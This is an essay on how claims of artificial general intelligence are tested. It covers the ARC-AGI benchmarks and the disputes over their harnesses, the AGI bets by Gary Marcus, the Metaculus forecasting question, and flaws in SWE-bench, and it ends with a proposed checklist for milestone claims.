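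The evidence that scores predict useful results outside the test is stronger for CASP than for any of the general measures. AlphaFold 2's high CASP score predicted useful results on other proteins, including the one whose structure Lupas's laboratory had been unable to solve. Human jobs differ from one another far more than proteins do, so success across jobs is harder to predict. The makers of a general measure would need to compare its scores with success at work they hadn't used to build it.

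## ARC-AGI, a test that is replaced when systems pass it

Most measures of general capability score what a system can already do when the test begins. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can reach any level of skill at a single task by building in knowledge of it or training on enough data, so the score is little guide to how the system would handle anything else. He designed the first ARC-AGI test to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Models have since done so well on that test and its two successors that ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, is considering what the next one should measure.

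### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet's argument explains why chess misled people. A person has to learn to play well, but a program's skill may come from its programmers. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He thinks people who complain about the AI effect confuse the intelligence of the researchers who wrote a chess program with the program they produced. He doesn't object to testing a skill when people want the skill itself, as CASP does for biologists.

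Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to the new situations. A simplified form is:

intelligence = average over the tasks of (skill gained × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how much the new situations differ from those the system has prepared for. Suppose two programs reach a skill of 80 on an unfamiliar game with a difficulty of 0.5. One needed 10 units of knowledge and experience, and the other needed 1,000. The first scores 4 on this game and the second scores 0.04, although they play equally well.

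Legg and Hutter's formula would score the two programs equally if they earned the same rewards, because it doesn't account for how much training an agent had before the test. Chollet's formula lowers the score for that training, but it is no easier to use. The full version relies on algorithmic information theory, the same mathematics of shortest programs that makes Legg and Hutter's formula impossible to calculate exactly. Outsiders also can't measure everything a commercial model learned during training.

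Chollet's practical solution was a set of puzzles that put people and machines on a roughly equal footing. They require only knowledge that people have from a very early age, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the answer to one shouldn't help with the next.

### A small puzzle

This invented puzzle uses the format of ARC-AGI-1. The letters stand for blue and red squares, and the dots stand for empty ones. The solver sees two examples of a grid before and after a change, then has to produce the missing grid.

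```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
. B .     . . .      . . .     . . .      B . .     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .      R . .  →  . . .      R . R  →  ? ? ?
. . .     . B .      . . .     R . .      . . .     ? ? ?
```

Example 1 fits at least three rules. The grid may have turned upside down, the square may have moved down two rows, or the square may have fallen to the bottom. Example 2 rules out the first two, because turning the grid upside down would leave the red square in the middle row and moving the square down two rows would push it off the edge.

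In the test grid, the left column has a blue square above a red one. Neither example shows two squares in one column, but most people would assume that the red square lands at the bottom and the blue one comes to rest on top of it, as solid objects do. The red square on the right falls too, which gives this answer:

```
. . .
B . .
R . R
```

A program trained on a million grids with falling squares could also solve this puzzle, but we would learn little from its answer about how it handles a new rule. The test's makers therefore keep the puzzles for official scoring private. Real ARC puzzles are larger than this example, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours.

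### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, developers then scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but by early 2024 the best score from any system was only about 34%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described the test as unbeaten on 5 December of that year, when the best score was 55.5% against a target of 85%.

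Fifteen days later Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Another configuration scored 87.5% using 172 times as much computing, which could have cost as much as $1.7 million if the price rose in proportion. People recruited online averaged 64% on a public set of similar puzzles. Chollet called the result a surprising and important leap in the ability to adapt to new tasks, since OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored only 5%.

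Chollet disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. The score is still meaningful, because o3 had to find rules it hadn't seen. But it had practised the format, so some of its skill may have been the kind that developers can produce with enough training data.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, but a solver now has to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol in the grid means. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version, reports that an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for ordinary language models and single-digit percentages for reasoning models.

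In April 2025, o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where ordinary people averaged 60%. This isn't exactly comparable with its 87.5% from December, because o3 was now running at a medium setting instead of the expensive configuration used then. Even so, the low score gave strong reason to doubt that the December result had shown o3 could work out new rules as well as people do.

The puzzles were harder for people too, which explains some of the drop. Training on similar puzzles may explain more of it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from its successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that training covered both early versions densely in this way, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned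 ARC-AGI, but the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much of the score came from that exposure, since a model that recognises the test may still have to work out the answers. The best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model trained on artificial puzzles, and frontier models later scored above the human average.

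The foundation defends the two versions by saying that their main achievement was to detect the arrival of reasoning models, which then made coding agents useful. If so, the scores predicted something beyond the test, which cannot be said of most measures of general capability. But the foundation drew this connection afterwards and from a single case.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation made 135 games and keeps 110 of them private.

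The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a system that matches the human baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40% for that game. A system with a total of 63% may have failed some levels, or it may have finished them all with about 26% more actions than the baseline.

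The claim that people can solve 100% of the games depends on how the games were selected. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished, though many games had six or more successes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A forum user, momom2, accuses the foundation of cooking its metrics to guarantee high human scores. "Cooking" is too strong, because the foundation states its selection rule openly, but the critic is right that 100% describes what some people can do on each game, not what a typical person does on all of them.

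The foundation also changed the baseline shortly after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that systems were first compared with the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player, so that one lucky run could not set the standard for a level. The foundation also began to give a little extra credit for beating the baseline on one level, which could make up for a weak result on another. Both changes made a high score easier to get, but companies had little to gain from them at the time, because every frontier model scored below 1% before and after.

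| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a solver does | Finds one rule from a few examples | Combines several rules | Discovers the rules and goal of a game |
| Average person | 64% on public puzzles | 60% | 48% on public games, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Early scores | 20% in the 2020 contest | 0% to single digits | Below 1% |
| Later scores | 87.5% for o3 in 2024 | Above the human average | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |

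### Two scores for one model

In July 2026, OpenAI published a complaint about the test's harness, the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The software also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories rather than deleting their oldest parts, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

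The foundation had reason to use such bare software. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness with some of the public games in mind. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had evidently built their understanding of the games into the harness. OpenAI's two settings, however, contain nothing about the games, and the company uses them in its ordinary products.

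In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra had only the notes it saved, while the Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Lowest score at any reasoning setting | 17.5% | 96.7% |
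| Main use | Comparing models on equal terms | Finding out what a model can do with its own memory features |

The adapter result seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and would do much worse if they had to forget it after every move. The Standard result is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed under the Standard conditions, which is reasonable, although no human tester had to do so.

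With the adapter and the most reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. But Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. Counting actions within a game also leaves out whatever Astra learned in training, which Chollet's formula takes into account.

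ARC Prize published the 99.9% result itself, so the choice of harness doesn't explain why OpenAI spoke of an AGI era and ARC Prize did not. The foundation called the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet," according to The Next Web.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* dates the release of the next Astra model to 17 November 2026. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the following day that it was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a gain of only a tenth of a point if the model used the adapter, but a much more interesting gain of 37 points if it used the Standard harness. According to The Next Web, Nvidia had already built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, up from a score of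 30.2% without it.

### Whether ARC Prize moves the goalposts

ARC Prize can be criticised for introducing a harder test whenever machines pass the old one, but its best defence is that its goal has not changed. Chollet tied intelligence to efficient learning in 2019, and the foundation still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also said, months before Astra, that the gap between AI and people is "definitionally a moving target" and would require new versions of the test. Under the criteria for a fair revision, this advance warning is a strong point in ARC Prize's favour.

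A critic could still use Chollet's own argument against him. He held that skill doesn't demonstrate intelligence, except for skill at learning new skills across a broad range of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games, and Astra learned them with fewer actions than most people. The reply has to be that a few dozen grid games aren't a broad range, which is plausible, since nobody would call a person generally capable just for being good at them. But the foundation put "AGI" in the test's name and said its official leaderboard would help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence, so it can hardly blame people for reading the score that way.

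The foundation's descriptions of what the tests measure have also become more modest. Chollet and his colleagues called generalization on new tasks "the essence of intelligence" in the report on the 2024 contest, and "a core aspect of intelligence" in the report on the 2025 contest. A machine with this ability would presumably be intelligent under the first description, but under the second it might still lack other core aspects of intelligence. The change may be only a matter of style, but it came after o3 and its successors had begun to show this ability.

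Press coverage made the promise sound larger. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributes the headline's claim to the foundation, but also reports Chollet's more careful statement that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. He and his foundation kept to the careful version in September. On balance, they didn't move the goalposts when they refused to call Astra AGI, though their earlier language made it easy to think they had.

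ARC Prize has also relaxed its rules. In April it wrote that the official leaderboard would score systems without a harness. In September, after OpenAI's complaint, it announced that it would list Provider Adapter results beside the Standard ones. This change favours companies with good memory features. Labelling the two results separately is sensible because readers can ignore whichever is irrelevant to their question.

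### When the series should stop

In December 2024, the month of o3's result, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. If he hadn't said this before, he can't claim that he set the standard before machines passed the first version of the test, though it does predate the other two versions. In January 2025, he and Knoop wrote in a foreword for ARC Prize (2025) that future versions would aim to shrink the gap between what is easy for humans and what is hard for AI "towards zero."

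Nobody could prove that no such task remains, but researchers could test the condition in practice using the foundation's own methods. In developing ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. Several independent teams could each invent a few hundred tasks a year, give them to ordinary people and to the best available system, and count the tasks that most people solve and the system doesn't. If the count stayed at zero for several years, it would be stubborn to insist that such a task exists.

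The teams would have to agree on what "easy" means. If it were enough for two people in ten to succeed at a task, as in ARC-AGI-3, the list would include tasks that most people fail. The teams would also have to decide whether physical tasks count. Almost anyone can tie a shoelace, so a system without hands might never qualify, however well it reasoned. A very capable system might also keep failing one trivial task, much as optical illusions fool intelligent people. Allowing a few such failures would make the standard easier to meet without changing its purpose.

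Tasks that are hard only for machines seem to be getting harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 lasted about one, and Astra nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. Companies also focused much more on the later versions, so general progress alone doesn't explain why those versions didn't last as long. But if such tasks were easy to invent, we would expect the foundation's later tests to have lasted longer.

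As of September, ARC Prize had not announced a fourth version, but it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. These would be worth measuring, but they aren't easy for regular humans. In 2025 the foundation had contrasted its puzzles with benchmarks that test "PhD++" skills. Most people would fail those benchmarks, and they would also fail a test of AI research. By Chollet's condition, a system could fail such a test and still be AGI. If ARC Prize denied that a system was AGI because it failed the test, it would be fair to accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts.

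## Fixing the standard before the result

On 6 September 2026, three days after GPT-6 Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) also found no definition, test or threshold in Huang's statement or in Brockman's. Marcus could fairly complain, because he had been publishing his own standard since 2022 and offering money on it. A standard published with a date is hard to change unnoticed, but it can still be a poor one, and someone has to judge whether it has been met.

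### Marcus's offer to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He took AGI to mean intelligence that is "flexible and general," with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. With help from Ernest Davis's earlier work with him, he turned this into five things he thought no AI would be able to do in 2029:

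- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including what motivates the characters;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

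Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Marcus left the choice of judges to ground rules the two men would agree on later. Other people soon matched his money, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer at five times the original stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. A week after the first letter, Musk had not replied. When he later predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, Marcus challenged him again. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus reported that an investor had offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

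The offer fixed the tasks, the pass mark and the year, but nobody had taken the other side, so Marcus could change the terms without anyone's agreement. In June 2024 he added a requirement that a single system do all three tasks. He labelled and dated the change, and it fits his original emphasis on generality, but it made the bet harder for Musk to win.

Marcus writes in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that many people's goalposts have moved but his have not. He dates his definition to May 2023 and the offer to Musk to about the same time, but the letter is a year older, so the written record supports his claim better than his memory does.

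### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

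At those stakes, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to break even. But both men promised to donate their own amounts either way, so the result decides only who picks the charities. Brundage therefore had less reason to be careful about the odds than someone who stood to lose $20,000.

A panel acceptable to both men will judge the bet, with broad discretion and months to decide if necessary. The judges will consider what is feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so AI can pass a task that no company has attempted. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but they may not use ten completely separate systems.

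The panel has not ruled on anything yet. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He is a party to the bet, so the table also gives the most relevant evidence from other sources. The middle column follows the bettors' grouping.

| Task | Whose level | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | No known pass |
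| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | No known pass |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions | Ordinary adult | No known pass, and models still make false statements |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Partial: Astra learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Partial: good but uneven scores on legal reasoning |
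| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | No known pass |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Exceptional | No known pass |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Exceptional | No known pass |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Exceptional | A proposed proof of a famous problem awaits independent checking |
| Convert published proofs into a checkable form | Exceptional | Partial: Astra has worked on one such proof |

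The evidence for the last two tasks comes from OpenAI. As AGI Society describes it, an unreleased model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, the judges will have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. They must also decide whether two models from one company count as separate systems.

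One formalised proof falls well short of the last task. Marcus and Brundage relaxed the task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, limiting it to proofs that rely only on theorems and definitions that existing formal libraries contain or nearly contain. In return, a system must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. Marcus and Brundage made this change openly, before any system had passed.

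Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores of 60% to 90% on tests in several professional fields, including legal reasoning, and calls such fields a great challenge because they demand reliability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a researcher at Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, who compares Astra's approach to that of "a discerning lawyer." His praise appeared in OpenAI's announcement and doesn't show how often Astra invents legal cases.

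### Tasks that most people can't do

Few people could write a prizewinning screenplay, and hardly anyone could also make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A reader told Marcus and Brundage that three of the tasks verge on superintelligence and that the terms probably favoured Marcus. Forrester makes the same charge more sharply, noting that Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write a definition of AGI that requires only the level of a well-educated adult, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks.

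The pass mark of eight tasks makes the problem worse. Six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that did all six would still need to do two of the exceptional ones to pass. The 2022 offer required only three tasks out of five, and most adults could manage the first two.

Forecasters seem to have noticed the difference. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. In an early copy of its page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, only 54 forecasters had taken part, and they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page listed a related question, with a forecast of 96%, on whether more than two of his earlier "proposed AI achievements" would happen before 2030. The later deadline explains some of this gap, but the list in the bet is also plainly harder.

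In Marcus's defence, Brundage accepted the list, and both men said they had drawn it from essays about AGI and about intelligence "on par with leading humans." They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that seven would disprove it. Marcus could therefore win the bet in a world that already has AGI by the definition he helped to write. The bet is fair, but it becomes reasonable to accuse him of moving the goalposts when he uses the ten tasks to reject a claim of AGI. He came close to doing that when he compared Brockman's remarks about Astra with the tasks.

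The bet also limits what Marcus can say if he loses. In 2026, Quattrociocchi, Marcus and colleagues contrasted general intelligence with success on "fixed or curated task batteries." The bet's ten tasks are such a battery, but if AI does eight of them, he can't dismiss the result for that reason without going back on the bet he signed.

Some tasks may be much harder to judge than others. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster grades his own predictions. He could easily mark one as achieved, that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, because several systems had perfect scores. Another required a text adventure game that he considered as good as a particular favourite, or a visual novel better than another. He marked this as not met, citing the agreement of two AI models. "Oscar-calibre" has the same weakness, because it depends on taste even when a panel judges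 it.

### A forecasting question that stays open

Metaculus has had a question about general AI open since January 2020. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets out the conditions. A single system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
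- reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, using images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified," able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress in the game. The question's author thought a typical college-educated person could easily do all of this, although by definition three quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile.

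Developers can meet the conditions with a demonstration or with a "confident credible statement" that their system satisfies them. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses will vote. This is more precise than almost any company's definition of AGI. But Metaculus later renamed the question to ask about the first "weakly general AI system." The author had said from the start that his bar was arguably somewhat low, so the new name may be more accurate. Still, it makes passing the same tests sound less impressive than in 2020, when a system that passed would have counted as an "artificial general intelligence" under the question's wording.

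By one count, AI has already met most of the conditions. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. He credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which leaves only the Atari game. The source is weak, and even if it reports Mollick correctly, his count is generous because he names three different models, whereas the question requires one. Outsiders also can't tell how many SAT exams were in a commercial model's training data.

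The Turing condition is open to dispute too. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because only it has an opponent, a judge who is trying to expose the machine. GPT-4.5 fooled students and paid volunteers in five-minute chats, but the question requires a system that passes reliably. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so nobody can settle the dispute by entering a system in it.

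The question stays open, then, because no developer has shown one system meeting all four conditions or credibly said that it could. Developers also have little reason to spend time on an old Atari game for the sake of a forecasting website. The median forecast has moved in a way that looks odd at first:

| Copy of the question | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably the earliest | 1,516 | 12 November 2027 |
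| End of August 2025 | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 |
| Late July 2026 | About 1,800 | 23 August 2028 |

The first row comes from an old copy kept by Metaculus, and the second from its *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Models improved greatly between the second and third rows, yet the expected date moved sixteen months later.

The median forecast would have moved later even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance of a date before 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance of one before 5 June 2030. The question was still open in July 2026, which ruled out the early dates and left all the probability on later ones. If we spread the August forecast evenly between the published dates and assume that forecasters learned nothing else, the median should have moved to about the middle of 2029. It moved less than that, so forecasters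 may have become slightly more optimistic.

A dispute over one question can stall on a technicality, but a large number of dated forecasts can still show which side was wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This result supports Todd's earlier argument that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he also reports that his own predictions were too low.

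### People who mark their own standards

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, published its definition of AGI in August 2025 and declared thirteen months later that Astra met the first of its four stages, "competent AGI." The firm deserves some credit for writing its criteria down first, and it contrasts itself with people who keep extending the definition. But it defines AGI as software that can act autonomously "across domains," while its first stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, so a system can reach that stage without meeting the firm's definition of AGI.

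Forrester also applied its own criteria, and did so leniently. The first stage includes carrying out interrelated tasks over days, but the published scoring doesn't cover whether Astra can do this. Forrester counted "self-learning" as met because Astra learned within a single session with the help of a special harness, although it then lost what it had learned. An independent judge might have reached the same verdict, but would probably have asked about the multi-day tasks.

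A standard can also be fixed in advance and strict, yet almost irrelevant to general intelligence. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The review marks his forecast false, but a very good narrow system would have met his definition.

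### What AGI tests could copy from CASP

CASP, the blind test that AlphaFold 2 won, had hidden answers, outside judges and a measurable target. People who test AGI claims could also hide the answers fairly easily, because new novels, films and exam papers appear every year, as new protein structures do. Marcus and Brundage already require a film that the system has not seen and forbid it to read the reviews.

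Testers would need a steady supply of such material, because to test a commercial model they usually have to send their questions to the company's computers, and the questions are then no longer entirely secret.

Outside judges can also work if the people affected by the verdict don't choose them alone. No members were ever publicly named for the panel in OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft, and the Metaculus author picks both of his fellow voters. Marcus and Brundage have a better rule, since each can veto the other's choice, though ideally they would have named the judges when they made the bet. Judges could also work blind, as CASP's do, and grade a screenplay or a legal brief without knowing whether a person wrote it. This would protect the verdict from bias for or against AI.

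CASP's practice of publishing every prediction would be easy to copy. A company could announce which tests it will run on a new model before running them, then publish all the results, so that it could not leave out an embarrassing one.

AGI tests can't fully copy the measurable target of protein-structure prediction, because they are all proxies for general intelligence. Testers could at least predict how well a system that passes will do on a different task.

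### When the fixed test is broken

A test that nobody may change will keep any mistakes it has. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether each repair works. OpenAI audited it in February 2026, concentrating on 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. In September the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed." Also in 2026, auditors found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

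The two faults in SWE-bench Verified distort scores in opposite directions. Bad tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, and problems a model has seen before can raise its score because it can solve them from memory. We can't assume that these effects cancel out, since one model may have seen many more of the problems than another.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it had an interest in which ones people used. But other programmers can check its complaint that the tests reject correct repairs by writing such a repair and running the tests, which makes dropping the benchmark a correction rather than an evasion.

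People who fix a standard in advance should therefore also say how they will correct it. Marcus and Brundage made their corrections publicly and by agreement. For a benchmark, the safest rule is to remove faulty questions for every system, recalculate all the old scores and publish both versions. This prevents anyone from correcting only the questions that hurt the system they favour.

### A short form for a milestone claim

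Most of these safeguards fit into six lines that someone could fill in before announcing a milestone:

1. **System and harness:** what exactly took the test, with which tools and how much time?
2. **Task:** what did it have to do?
3. **Pass mark:** what result counts as success, and when did anyone write that down?
4. **Prior exposure:** what had it seen that resembles the test?
5. **Predicted transfer:** what else should it now be able to do?
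6. **Refuting result:** what finding would make the claimant withdraw the claim?

The table shows the form filled in for AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, first for the claim that it could predict the structures of single proteins, then for the claim that its success was a step toward general intelligence.

| Line | Claim about protein structures | Claim about general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| System and harness | AlphaFold 2, with databases of related sequences and up to three weeks per protein | The same |
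| Task | Predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences | The same |
| Pass mark | A GDT of about 90, though no record shows that CASP set it beforehand | Blank |
| Prior exposure | About 170,000 public structures, none newer than April 2018; the test answers were secret | The same |
| Predicted transfer | Similar accuracy on ordinary proteins newer than the training data | Blank |
| Refuting result | Large errors on most of those newer proteins | Blank |

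The first claim is weak on only one line, the pass mark, and researchers have since tested the claim's prediction. Everything filled in for the second claim comes from the first. The second claim's three blank lines are the ones that would connect proteins to general intelligence, and a higher GDT score could not fill in any of them.

Somebody who believed the second claim in December 2020 could have filled them in. They might have predicted that within five years a single network of AlphaFold 2's design would learn ten unrelated scientific tasks without specialists rebuilding it for each one. They could have set the pass mark at eight successes out of ten, and agreed that needing a separate, specially built system for every new task would refute the claim.
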